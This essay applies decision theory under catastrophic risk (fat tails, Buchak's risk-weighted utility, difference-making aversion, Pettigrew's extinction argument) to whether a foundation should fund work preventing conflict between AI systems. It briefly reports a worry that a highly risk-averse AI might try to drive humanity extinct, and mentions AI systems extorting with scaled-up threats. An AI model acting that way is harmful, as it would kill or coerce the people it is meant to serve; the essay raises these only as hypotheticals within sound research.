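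Suppose disasters come in grades, each leaving a tenth of the consumption left by the grade before, and an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much at each new grade. If each grade were 1,000 times rarer than the last, each would add less to the average value of an extra unit, and the total would approach a finite limit. With a fat tail of the kind Weitzman derives, the second, third and fourth grades might be only 16, 5 and 3 times rarer than the grade before. Each grade then adds more than the last, so the total grows without limit.

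Nobody would pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman puts a floor under consumption, a level that stands for the death of civilization. The floor depends on the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own end. He compares this rate to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of dying. The dismal theorem holds that, for any finite amount of data, the amount people should pay rises without limit as the society's rate rises. The analysis therefore depends on a rate that is probably very large and that no one can measure. He calculates that if it is 1,000 times annual consumption per person, a society should give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life.

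### Nordhaus's objections

The economist William Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), develops this reply and first objects to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. On that assumption, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. Since societies don't behave like this, he thinks near-zero consumption should count as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

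Nordhaus also argues that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if it is fat enough relative to people's risk aversion. Suppose the probability of a collapse follows a power law, so that each further halving of consumption is 2ᵏ times rarer, where *k* is the Pareto parameter. If relative risk aversion is *a*, each halving also makes the loss 2 to the power of (*a* − 1) times worse. For the expected loss to be infinite, the loss must grow at least as fast as the probability shrinks, so Nordhaus's condition is that risk aversion is greater than one plus the Pareto parameter.

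To estimate the Pareto parameter, Nordhaus collected output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and looked at declines over ten-year periods. Wars caused many of the worst declines. The estimate was 4.22 for all declines of at least 15%, and 2.36 for declines of more than 70%. With a parameter of 3, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. Weitzman himself used 2 as a plausible figure for risk aversion.

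These data are the closest thing to a test, but they are inconclusive. The estimate for the deepest collapses, 2.36, has a standard error of 0.75, and Nordhaus warns that his overlapping periods make such errors look smaller than they are. A value two standard errors lower, 0.86, would make the expected loss infinite at a risk aversion of 2. The fall from 4.22 to 2.36 is also what one would expect if the tail were fatter than a power law in consumption, as it is in Weitzman's model. On the other hand, the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National disasters may also be a poor guide to global ones, because a ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid.

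Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered the first version of these objections by conceding that the infinity isn't literal and can be removed by cutting off the tail or changing the utility function. But the amount worth paying then depends on where and how one does this, and there is no evidence for where the cut should be. He compared the problem to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The world avoided nuclear war, but he thinks people were right to worry, and a calculation made at the time would have depended heavily on guesses about the probability and the harm.

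### Is the tail of AI conflict fat?

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation among other dangers that might call for the same analysis, though he suspected that climate change was the most serious. AI conflict is similar in that its worst case is open-ended and there is almost no record to learn from.

In the worked example, a fat tail could change the choice even for a foundation that simply maximizes expected value. Suppose there is a second grade of conflict with a value of −10,000, ten times as bad as the first, and a probability of 0.1%, a tenth of the first's. If the conflict programme halves that probability too, its benefit rises from 5.5 to about 10.6, more than the gains programme's 9.9. Each further grade that was ten times worse and ten times rarer than the one before would add about another 5. If each grade were instead ten times worse but a hundred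 times rarer, all the extra grades together would add less than 1, and the gains programme would stay ahead.

The relevant evidence is therefore how quickly conflicts become rarer as they become worse. One source is the record of human wars, if AI systems fight for similar reasons. Another is simulated crises, provided that researchers count outcomes at every level of severity. Payne's 21 games fit the pattern of a fat tail, because all-out nuclear war was about seven times rarer than the use of tactical weapons but would kill far more than seven times as many people. However, the games rewarded escalation, and their scale stopped at all-out war, so they provide no evidence about anything worse.

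Evidence about mechanisms could also help researchers judge how fat the tail is. Losses that multiply at each step, as when every retaliation is several times larger than the attack before it, tend to produce a fat tail. So would extortion in which AI systems can easily scale up a threat. Firm limits on what any system controls would cut the tail off. Weitzman gives two examples of how knowledge thins a tail. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past impacts to put the risk from large asteroids very low. For genetically modified crops, he argues that natural selection has already tried countless mutations, so an artificial one is unlikely to overrun the wild. Researchers have neither kind of knowledge about conflict between advanced AI systems. By his reasoning, their probabilities should have a fat tail until they learn more, but that tail would reflect their ignorance rather than a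 discovery about conflict.

Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem doesn't include policies, and that a terrible tail is irrelevant to a decision if no available option can change it. If the conflict programme prevents only the milder wars and has no effect on the ones valued at −10,000, its benefit stays at 5.5 however bad the tail is. Supporters of work on AI conflict who rely on the worst cases therefore need to show that the work would make those cases less likely or less severe.

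Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposes that American agencies keep using cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Because of fat tails, he would also require them to justify their decisions fully in words, so that officials don't rely on the numbers alone.

### How much risk aversion?

The ranking of the two programmes depends on the exponent or the share, so the foundation needs a reason for the value it chooses. Buchak holds that people can rationally differ in their attitude to risk. That suits her example of someone choosing between two jobs, who will live with the result. But the foundation's choice affects everyone who might die in a war or enjoy a richer peace, and those people have different attitudes to risk. Many defenders of expected value consider any curve but the straight line irrational, but even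 someone who disagrees has to say which curve to use.

One approach is to ask what people choose in simpler cases. These could involve saving lives, which avoids the complication that extra money is worth less and less. Under *p*ᵏ, an exponent of 1.8 makes an even chance of saving 100 people worth the same as saving about 29 for certain. Someone who would rather save 28 for certain than take that chance is cautious enough to fund the conflict programme. Someone who would take the chance unless they could save at least 40 for certain has an exponent of no more than about 1.3, and should fund the gains programme.

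This test depends on the shape of the curve as well as its overall steepness. A foundation that averages the worst 56% of cases is equally close to the tipping point, but it would value the even chance of saving 100 at only 11 lives. The choice between the programmes depends on how much a chooser inflates a small chance of the worst outcome, and answers about even chances don't show that. Everyday behaviour is little help either. Stefánsson observes that people will cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, which suggests that they don't give small chances of death enormous weight. But a death in traffic leaves the rest of the world intact, so people may weigh a small chance of a global catastrophe differently.

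For AI systems, Forethought can choose *α* more practically, by looking at how the systems would behave. If *α* were 10,000 times lower, the price of cooperation in the example would rise from $394 to $3.94 million. If *α* were much higher, the AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than take a 51% chance of $394. The foundation can't choose its own attitude to risk in the same way, because judging which results were best would require the rule it is trying to find.

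Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny risk of something worse. A foundation that finds this unacceptable has at least a reason to keep its own risk aversion moderate. It also has to decide which risk it wants to avoid. The rules here concern how badly the world might turn out, whereas someone who mainly dislikes the chance that their own money will achieve nothing may prefer the gains programme.

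Moderate risk aversion changes the ranking only within a narrow range of probabilities. With an exponent of 3, at which a 50% chance of saving 100 people is worth less than saving 13 for certain, the conflict programme wins if the probability of conflict is above about 0.6%. Above 1.8%, it wins without any risk aversion. At 0.1%, it wins only if the exponent is at least about 18 or the foundation considers no more than the worst 5.6% of cases. At 0.02%, the exponent has to be about 90, and a foundation that cautious would rather save 41 people for certain than have a 99% chance of saving 100.

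## Can risk aversion count against conflict reduction?

Risk aversion favours the conflict programme when the foundation worries about how badly the world might turn out. Many donors also worry that their own money will achieve nothing or do harm, an attitude called *difference-making risk aversion*. A donor with this attitude would rather pay for malaria nets that almost certainly help a few people than fund a project that will probably fail but would help far more people on average.

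A foundation with this attitude looks only at how much each programme changes the outcome compared with doing nothing. The conflict programme has a 0.5% chance of a gain of 1,100 and otherwise changes nothing. The gains programme has a 99% chance of a gain of 10. The foundation can apply Buchak's formula, which weights worse outcomes more heavily than their probabilities alone would, to these differences instead of to the total value of the future. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the conflict programme scores 0.005² × 1,100, or about 0.03, and the gains programme scores 0.99² × 10, or about 9.8.

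| What the foundation measures | Conflict programme | Gains programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| Improvement in the risk-weighted value of the future | 10.9 | 9.8 |
| Risk-weighted value of its own difference | 0.03 | 9.8 |

The last two rows use the same curve, but the conflict programme comes out ahead if the foundation is averse to bad futures and far behind if it is averse to wasting its money.

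A worse catastrophe strengthens the case for the conflict programme less under risk aversion about the difference one makes than under expected value. If conflict had a value of −10,000, the programme's expected improvement would be about 50, five times that of the gains programme. But a foundation that applied *r*(*p*) = *p*ᵏ to the difference it makes would still fund the gains programme if *k* were above about 1.3. With *k* at 2, the conflict programme would come first only if the value of conflict were below about −392,000, compared with −1,880 under expected value.

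### When prevention might backfire

The worked example assumes that the conflict programme can't do harm, but real work on AI conflict might. Helping AI systems verify each other's commitments could prevent a war, but it could also encourage the kind of binding threat that starts one.

Suppose the conflict programme also had a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophic war that would not otherwise have happened. It would still reduce the overall probability of conflict, from 1% to 0.7%. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a foundation averse to bad futures would score it 84.7, compared with 78.1 for doing nothing. A foundation averse to doing harm itself would score it −4.4, which is worse than doing nothing. Even a one-in-80,000 chance of causing a war would cancel the programme's benefit for the second foundation, although the programme would be 400 times more likely to prevent a war than to cause one.

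A negative score would stay negative even if the stakes were larger. If a war were 100 times worse, preventing one would be about 100 times better and causing one about 100 times worse.

### Duffy's comparison of charities

Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), published by the research organization Rethink Priorities, examines how much these attitudes matter for real donations. Duffy estimates what $1,000 achieves when spent on malaria nets, campaigns to get companies to stop caging hens, improvements on shrimp farms, or projects that reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's future.

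The model includes two types of existential-risk project. The "risky" type does more good on average than the "conservative" type, but it is less likely to have any effect, and any effect it has is less certain to be good. Duffy modeled each type twice, assuming that its effects last 100 to 1,000 years in one run and 10,000 to 100,000 years in the other.

Besides expected value, Duffy used four rules. The first applies Buchak's formula to the state of the whole world, where the bad possibilities are that humanity loses its future and that hens or shrimp are suffering immensely. Under the next two, a donation gets credit only when it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. One of these applies Buchak's formula to the donation's effect, as in the worked example, and the other gives a harmful effect extra weight according to its size. Under the last rule, a donation gets credit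 for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened, but less favourable estimates of the reduction get extra weight.

The table shows some of the results for projects with the longer-lasting effects. A score of 3 means $1,000 produces at least 1,000 units of value, and each extra point means ten times more. A score of −3 means $1,000 does more than 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between rules, so the scores are best compared within a column.

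| Use of the money | Expected value | Averse to bad states of the world | Averse to achieving nothing or doing harm | Cautious about whether the risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Campaigns for caged hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Existential-risk projects rank first on expected value, and they still do for a donor who is averse to bad states of the world. For a donor who is moderately averse to achieving nothing, both the risky and the conservative existential-risk projects are worse than keeping the money. A donor who is cautious about whether the risk falls would reject the risky project but rank the conservative one above everything else in the table.

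Even mild risk aversion produces the negative results. Given a choice between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000, someone who maximizes expected value will take the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. Duffy found that someone who would insist on at least 3% should not fund any of the existential-risk projects in the model.

If that person weights probabilities by *p*ᵏ, the 3% threshold implies an exponent of about 1.3. This is less risk-averse than the 1.8 at which a foundation concerned with bad futures starts to prefer the conflict programme. At 1.3, the foundation could accept the programme only if it were less than about one-seventh as likely to cause a war as to prevent one. If the programme's chance of preventing a war were one in a million instead of one in 200, it could be no more than about a hundredth as likely to cause one. A single donation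 has only a tiny chance of averting a global catastrophe, which helps explain why even the conservative projects fail.

Duffy's companion report for Rethink Priorities, which counts only the benefits to people over the next few generations, gives more detail about the chances of doing harm. The least reliable projects have a 20% chance of having any effect, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good. For the most reliable, both figures are 90%. Every project whose effect had a 55% chance of being good became worse than doing nothing under slight aversion to achieving nothing or doing harm. Those with a 90% chance remained worthwhile under small to moderate aversion.

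Neither report models AI conflict. The catastrophes they model deprive people of a future or kill large numbers, and Duffy names risks of future suffering as a possible extension. Any conclusion about reducing AI conflict is therefore an inference from similar projects. Research on AI conflict has a small chance of making the decisive difference, and it is uncertain whether it would help or harm, since the Center on Long-Term Risk itself studies how promoting its proposals could backfire. Both features would count against the research under the rules that give credit only for catastrophes averted.

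A foundation could avoid that result by counting a reduction in probability as a difference. In the worked example, the conflict programme is certain to halve the probability of war, which is worth 5.5, but the gains programme is worth 9.9 by the same measure and still comes first. If conflict had a value of −10,000, the conflict programme would be certain to make a difference of about 50, and aversion to achieving nothing would no longer count against it.

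### Choosing an option that is worse for the world

Aversion to making no difference, which may look as reasonable as aversion to bad futures, can lead a donor to choose something that is plainly worse for everyone else. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a coin toss. In the version below, the numbers are the total value of the world.

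| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 22 |

Option A gives equal chances of a world worth 10 or 20, and option B gives equal chances of a world worth 10 or 22. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B, because it raises the better outcome and leaves the worse one unchanged.

B *stochastically dominates* A, which means it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. Both options are certain to reach 10 and have a 50% chance of reaching 20, but only B can reach 22. Risk aversion about the value of the world never favors a stochastically dominated option.

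Risk aversion about the difference one makes does count against conflict reduction. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², A scores 10 and B scores 0.25 × 22 = 5.5, so the donor chooses A. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such a preference can't be purely benevolent, since benevolence means wanting the world to be better.

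The principle doesn't decide between the foundation's two programmes. The conflict programme is more likely to lead to a future worth at least 100 (99.5% against 99%), but only the gains programme can lead to one worth 110, so neither dominates the other. A foundation that funds the gains programme because it dislikes long odds is not making the mistake in the coin example. But the conflict programme resembles option B in that it helps only when doing nothing would leave the world at its worst, and a foundation that considers only the difference it makes ignores this.

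Greaves and colleagues also describe how risk aversion can lead a group of donors to a worse outcome. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one succeeds if both are chosen. If the harm is small enough and both donors are averse to achieving nothing, both will choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do some harm, but if both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm.

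This objection has less force against donors who avoid work on AI conflict, because the risks of funding that work don't cancel out in the same way. If a hundred foundations fund research to prevent the same war, and peace would have held anyway, all hundred achieve nothing. Spreading money across unrelated dangers, such as pandemics and AI conflict, would make it more likely that some of the work makes a difference.

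*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) uses stochastic dominance to defend most of the recommendations of expected value maximization. The argument depends on great uncertainty about things that the choice does not affect, such as how much happiness and suffering exists elsewhere in the universe. Suppose this background could be worth anything across a range of many thousands, with no value much more likely than those near it. The gains programme's 99% chance of adding 10 then raises the probability of reaching any given total by more than the conflict programme's 0.5% chance of adding 1,100, because its expected addition is larger. The gains programme would therefore dominate, and even a foundation averse to bad futures would have to fund it. If conflict had a value of −10,000 and the background were uncertain enough, the conflict programme would dominate instead.

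This works only if the uncertainty about background value is much larger than the stakes of the choice, and extreme values are not too improbable. That is easy to accept for an ordinary donation but harder to accept when the choice affects the whole future of civilization, because that future might contain most of the value we have reason to be uncertain about.

### Two defences of wanting to make a difference

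The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, who worked with Duffy to develop one of the rules in the Rethink Priorities model, has explored two defences of difference-making risk aversion. One is that it may be a good working method for people who ultimately care about the world as a whole. A donor can make an educated guess about how many people some malaria nets will save, but has no idea how much value the world will contain afterwards. Avoiding actions that could easily fail or do harm might then be a sensible way to improve the world without being able to measure its total value.

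The method needs a safeguard against dominated choices like option A. Clatterbuck suggests that donors may avoid such choices if the background doesn't vary with their own success. Clatterbuck also thinks that giving to malaria charities instead of existential-risk projects is probably not a dominated choice, but doubts that the method usually leads to the best results. The method is also poorly suited to preventing AI conflict, because success there depends entirely on how the world would have gone without the donor.

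The other defence is that making a difference has moral value in itself. Greaves and colleagues suspect that donors who prefer sure results want their own lives to be meaningful, which is not the same as wanting to help. Clatterbuck replies that people can have the same preference about what others do. A philanthropist might move millions of dollars from helping malnourished children to helping farmed insects, because there is a 1% chance that insects can suffer and there are so many of them. An observer might object that the money will almost certainly achieve nothing, without being concerned about the meaning of either person's life. It might likewise be a tragedy if humanity spent all its spare resources on preventing an AI war that was never going to happen.

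Clatterbuck adds that people give moral credit to those who actually bring about a good result, as well as to those who make one more likely. Some also think improvement matters for its own sake, and would prefer a life that starts badly and gets better to one that starts well and gets worse, even if both contain the same amount of happiness. Clatterbuck offers these as common intuitions and doesn't claim they prove the case.

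Even someone who shares these intuitions has to say what baseline the difference is measured from, and the baseline can decide the choice. Suppose the foundation has funded the conflict programme for years and treats continuing to fund it as the baseline. Switching to the gains programme would then have a 99% chance of adding 10 and a 0.5% chance of losing 1,100. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the switch scores −1.2, so the foundation should keep funding the conflict programme. For a foundation that had always funded the gains programme, switching to the conflict programme scores about −10, so it should also keep its current programme, even though both foundations have the same attitude to risk and face the same facts.

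### When the worst future is a long one

Longtermists hold that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and improving it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that longtermists who are even moderately risk-averse may have to work towards human extinction, because a long future might be terrible.

Pettigrew's model has four possible futures. The long ones last a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life.

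| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support a charity that makes extinction less likely or one that brings about a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Either choice changes the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. The happy future is 100 times more likely than the miserable one, so preventing extinction has a much higher expected value.

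The order reverses if the donor uses Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*¹·⁵, a modest degree of risk aversion at which a 50% chance of 100 is worth about as much as 35 for certain. The weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future then counts almost five times as much as the happy one, so making both less likely is an improvement.

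Pettigrew suggests that this conclusion might apply even to donors who are not risk-averse themselves. Suppose a climber is leading eight people roped together and has to decide, without consulting them, whether to continue to the summit and risk serious injury to everyone. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back, although they all agree about the chances, how good reaching the summit would be, and how bad an injury would be. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who risk harming others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so a donor whose choice affects the whole future should be cautious on their behalf.

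Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on the argument. Many readers will take it as a reason to reject the longtermists' values or their way of adding them up, and Pettigrew is neutral on this. The result holds under many changes to the model, including a higher probability of extinction. It is easier to overturn if the charity that prevents extinction also improves the futures in which humanity survives. With an exponent of 1.5, modest improvements are enough to put that charity first, but with an exponent of 2 the improvements would have to be dramatic.

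The rules in the worked example can also favour an end to humanity. Suppose a certain, painless end has a value of 0. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², doing nothing scores 78.1, and a certain end becomes preferable only if the exponent exceeds about 9.5. A foundation that averages the worst 5% of cases would choose a certain end over any of the options, because even the conflict programme scores below 0 on that measure, and doing nothing and the gains programme score far lower. Maximin also favours a certain end, since 0 is better than −1,000. Forethought worries that a very risk-averse AI might try to drive humanity extinct, and a foundation that took these rules literally would have the same reason to do so.

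### Preventing the worst without ending the future

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject each step of Pettigrew's argument. They think the common intuition that the climber should turn back comes more naturally from a duty not to risk serious harm to people who have not agreed to it. They don't claim that this duty exists, only that it would explain the intuition without requiring the climber to adopt the others' attitudes to risk. It would also explain why it seems fine to give someone who might be risk-averse a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since the ticket can't harm them.

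They also point out that a choice about the distant future affects who will exist and what those people will be like. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who has an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The child born now would grow up cautious, and the later child adventurous. If the couple have the child now, that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have waited. If they wait, the later child's attitude implies that they should not have. Donors who must adopt the attitudes of the people they affect can therefore be wrong whatever they choose.

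Their most important objection for work on AI conflict is that extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. A donor who fears permanent tyranny or terrible wars can work against those dangers directly. For any given reduction in the probability of a miserable future, shifting that probability to a happy or middling future is better than shifting it to extinction. By stochastic dominance, this holds for every degree of risk aversion. Humanity is also very unlikely to agree to end itself, so anyone trying to hasten extinction would probably have to use means such as war, biological weapons or reckless AI development. A failed attempt could leave the survivors in the kind of future the donor wanted to avoid.

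The conflict programme takes the direct approach. It moves half a percentage point of probability from a future worth −1,000 to one worth 100, whereas a programme that replaced the same wars with a painless extinction would move it to one worth 0. Pettigrew's argument can even strengthen the case for conflict reduction compared with general work against extinction. Preventing extinction makes every long future more likely, including the terrible ones, but preventing AI systems from carrying out threats of mass suffering removes some of the worst futures and leaves the good ones in place.

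The same reasoning counts against preventing some other conflicts. A war that ended civilization quickly would have a value near 0, like extinction. For a donor with Pettigrew's numbers and an exponent of 1.5, preventing it would do more harm than good, because it would raise the chance of a long and miserable future along with the chance of a happy one. Preventing war by letting one power dominate everyone else could be worse still, since Pettigrew's example of a miserable future is one in which a small oligarchy has enslaved most of humanity. A risk-averse donor therefore has a strong reason to fund conflict prevention only if the resulting peace is likely to be good.

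## Why do defenders of expected value reject these rules, and what is the reply?

A foundation that gives bad outcomes extra weight can justify funding the conflict programme, but many decision theorists think such weighting is irrational. They argue that expected value does best in the long run, that it follows from simple principles of consistency, and that anyone who departs from it can end up with a worse result through a series of choices. These arguments are most persuasive for bets and insurance, where people face many similar choices, whereas a catastrophic war between AI systems might happen only once, and nobody could make up the loss afterwards.

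### Averages over a long run

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao imagines an official who has to respond to a deadly disease that has infected 1,000 people. A risky response has a 50% chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. A safe response saves exactly 400. Many people would choose the safe response. But over 100 independent outbreaks, always choosing the safe response would save 40,000 people, while always choosing the risky one would save 50,000 on average, with only a 2.8% chance of saving 40,000 or fewer.

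Zhao thinks this simple argument fails because nobody faces the same choice 100 times, and because a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the kind of bad luck that the 2.8% represents. Zhao's own version treats each choice as part of a long series of different choices, made over a lifetime or by everyone together. If the series is long enough and the risks are independent, almost any risk-averse person would prefer a policy of always taking the option with the higher expected value. Zhao then argues that people should follow the policy they prefer for the series, even in a single case where they would rather play safe.

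The exceptions are extremely risk-averse agents, for whom losses become exponentially worse as they grow. The curve that Forethought recommends for AI systems has this shape. With *α* at 0.01, such a system would refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and would also refuse a hundred of these bets offered together.

Zhao concedes that the argument fails when the stakes of one decision far outweigh those of all the others, so it does not carry over to catastrophic conflict. The independence condition also fails, because when foundations try to prevent the same war, their results all depend on whether that one war happens.

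Repeatedly risking an irreversible catastrophe also makes it more likely to happen eventually. A civilization that runs a 1% risk of destroying itself on each of a hundred occasions has a 37% chance of surviving them all, and halving each risk raises this to 61%. An expected-value calculation can allow for this by counting everything the catastrophe would prevent. But later successes can't compensate for the failure, so the argument that gains and losses average out in the long run gives the foundation no reason to use expected value here.

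### The Allais choices

The standard modern defence of expected utility starts from axioms, which are conditions that consistent choices should meet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Savage, proved that anyone who obeys certain axioms chooses as if they were maximizing expected *utility*, where utility is a number assigned to each outcome. The most disputed axiom, Savage's sure-thing principle, implies that if two options have the same result in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom applies the same idea to probabilities.

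The economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that many sensible people violate this principle. Suppose someone will draw one ticket out of 100, and you have to make two separate choices.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier option | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer option | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
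| Second choice, riskier option | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. But within each choice, both options give the same prize on tickets 12–100, and on the other tickets the two choices are identical. The sure-thing principle therefore requires people to take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

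No assignment of utilities fits the common pattern. Let $0 have a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1. The riskier option in the first choice has an expected utility of 0.89 plus a tenth of the utility of $5 million, so preferring the certain million means that $5 million has a utility below 1.1. Preferring the riskier option in the second choice means that $5 million has a utility above 1.1.

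Risk-weighted expected utility allows this pattern. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utilities of 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, the certain million scores 1 in the first choice and the riskier option scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the second choice, the safer option scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and the riskier one scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02.

The foundation's choice can show the same pattern. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², it prefers the conflict programme by 89.0 to 87.9. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that AI systems turn out to be so cooperative that the future is worth 110 whatever the foundation does. Otherwise everything is as before. The conflict programme now scores 97.0 and the gains programme 98.9, so the foundation switches to the gains programme, even though it has only learned of a possibility in which its choice doesn't matter. It switches because *p*² cuts the weight of the conflict programme's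 50% chance of reaching 110 to 0.25, but barely reduces the weight of the gains programme's 99.5% chance. Under expected value, the added possibility halves the difference between the programmes without changing their order.

The axioms still permit a different kind of caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that utility need not be proportional to value. Even someone who measures outcomes by total welfare could use any increasing function of it as their utility. A foundation could count each unit of value below zero double, which gives catastrophic conflict a utility of −2,000. That loss exceeds the break-even loss of 1,880, so the foundation would put conflict first without violating any axiom. Ruling this out requires an argument that utility should match value.

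### Buchak's reply

*Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) defends the reasoning behind the Allais pattern. In the first choice, one option guarantees a million dollars, and this much better minimum outweighs everything else. In the second choice, both options will probably pay nothing, so one might as well try for the larger prize. On this view, the value of a chance depends on the rest of the gamble. The review *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that a 20% chance of a million dollars can be worth more than twice as much to a risk-averse person as a 10% chance. According to Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximizing expected utility is rational but denies that rationality requires it.

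Buchak also has some evidence that people endorse this reasoning when they reflect on it. In a 1968 experiment, 40% of participants made the Allais choices. Given written arguments for both sides, 80% found the Allais reasoning more logical, but 50% did in a second version. People may have other reasons for the same choices, though. The philosopher James Joyce attributes them to an irrational tendency to overvalue losses, measured from a starting point that depends on how someone describes the problem. In a small study with health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 people made the Allais choices, and the seven who explained both choices gave reasons that supported Buchak's explanation, Joyce's, or a mixture.

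Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a problem that matters more for the foundation. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because the winner's life could still go well or badly. When they replaced each prize with a realistic spread of possible lives, risk-weighting no longer produced the Allais choices for any exponent. Buchak answered that money mainly protects people from the worst possibilities, which gives the spread a different shape, and that people in thought experiments treat the prizes as final. Thoma and Weisberg find technical and philosophical problems with both answers in *No escape from Allais* (2019).

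A peaceful future isn't a final outcome either. Suppose the value of 100 for peace is an average, and peace is equally likely to be worth −400 or 600, with the gains programme adding 10 in either case. The expected values don't change, but with *r*(*p*) = *p*², the conflict programme now scores −158.5 and the gains programme −157.1, so the ranking reverses. Buchak agrees that her rule applies only to fully described outcomes. The foundation can't describe every possible peaceful future, so it can't be sure its simplified table gives the answer her rule would give.

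Rachael Briggs has objected that people who use Buchak's rule lose a valuable way to simplify decisions. Buchak (2015), in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, denies that this makes them irrational but grants that such objections show some drawbacks of her theory.

### Choices in sequence

Joyce illustrates how risk-weighting can go wrong with a man called Jacob, who values money at face value and uses *r*(*p*) = *p*². One bookmaker offers to sell him a bet for 10 cents that pays a dollar if an event with a 30% probability happens. A second bookmaker offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. If Jacob considers the offers one at a time, he refuses the first because the bet is worth only 0.3² dollars, or 9 cents, to him, and he refuses the second because he would want 51 cents to risk having to pay a dollar. Accepting both would have guaranteed him a profit of 40 cents.

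Buchak replies that this happens only if Jacob ignores upcoming offers. If he expects both offers, he compares four plans and chooses to accept both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he may miss the profit, but he never knowingly turns it down.

Planning is harder when the planner learns along the way, as a foundation that funds research year after year will. Suppose the foundation faces the 50% chance of very cooperative AI systems and chooses the gains programme. Before the work begins, it learns that the systems will not be very cooperative. It now prefers the conflict programme by 89.0 to 87.9, so it will accept a loss of 1 to switch. It would have done better to choose the conflict programme at the start, because the result would have been the same if the systems had been very cooperative and better by 1 if they had not.

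A foundation that foresees the switch can choose the conflict programme immediately, but it then scores 97.0 instead of the 98.9 it could have had by funding the gains programme without learning how cooperative AI systems will be. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.9 points to avoid finding out, which is strange for an organization that funds research on those systems.

The foundation could instead choose the gains programme and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. It then avoids both losses. But once it learns that the lucky possibility is gone, it has to accept twice the risk of war for the sake of a plan that made sense only while that possibility was open. This is harder to defend than sticking to a plan when doing so costs a few cents.

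Zhao also relies on resolute choice, since a risk-averse person who prefers the long-run policy may still be tempted to play safe in a single case. Defenders of expected value who use Zhao's argument therefore can't object when a risk-weighting planner sticks to a plan in the same way. Those who reject resolute choice can use the sequential argument against Buchak, but they can't also use Zhao's argument for expected value.

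### Why maximin fares worse

Maximin is more vulnerable to these objections than moderate risk-weighting. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², one risky response to Zhao's disease is worth 250 lives, fewer than the 400 that the safe response saves. But a hundred risky responses are worth about 47,200 lives, more than the 40,000 that a hundred safe responses save, so a moderately risk-averse official accepts the risky policy over the long run. Under maximin, the official has to choose the safe response however many outbreaks there are, because all the risky responses might fail.

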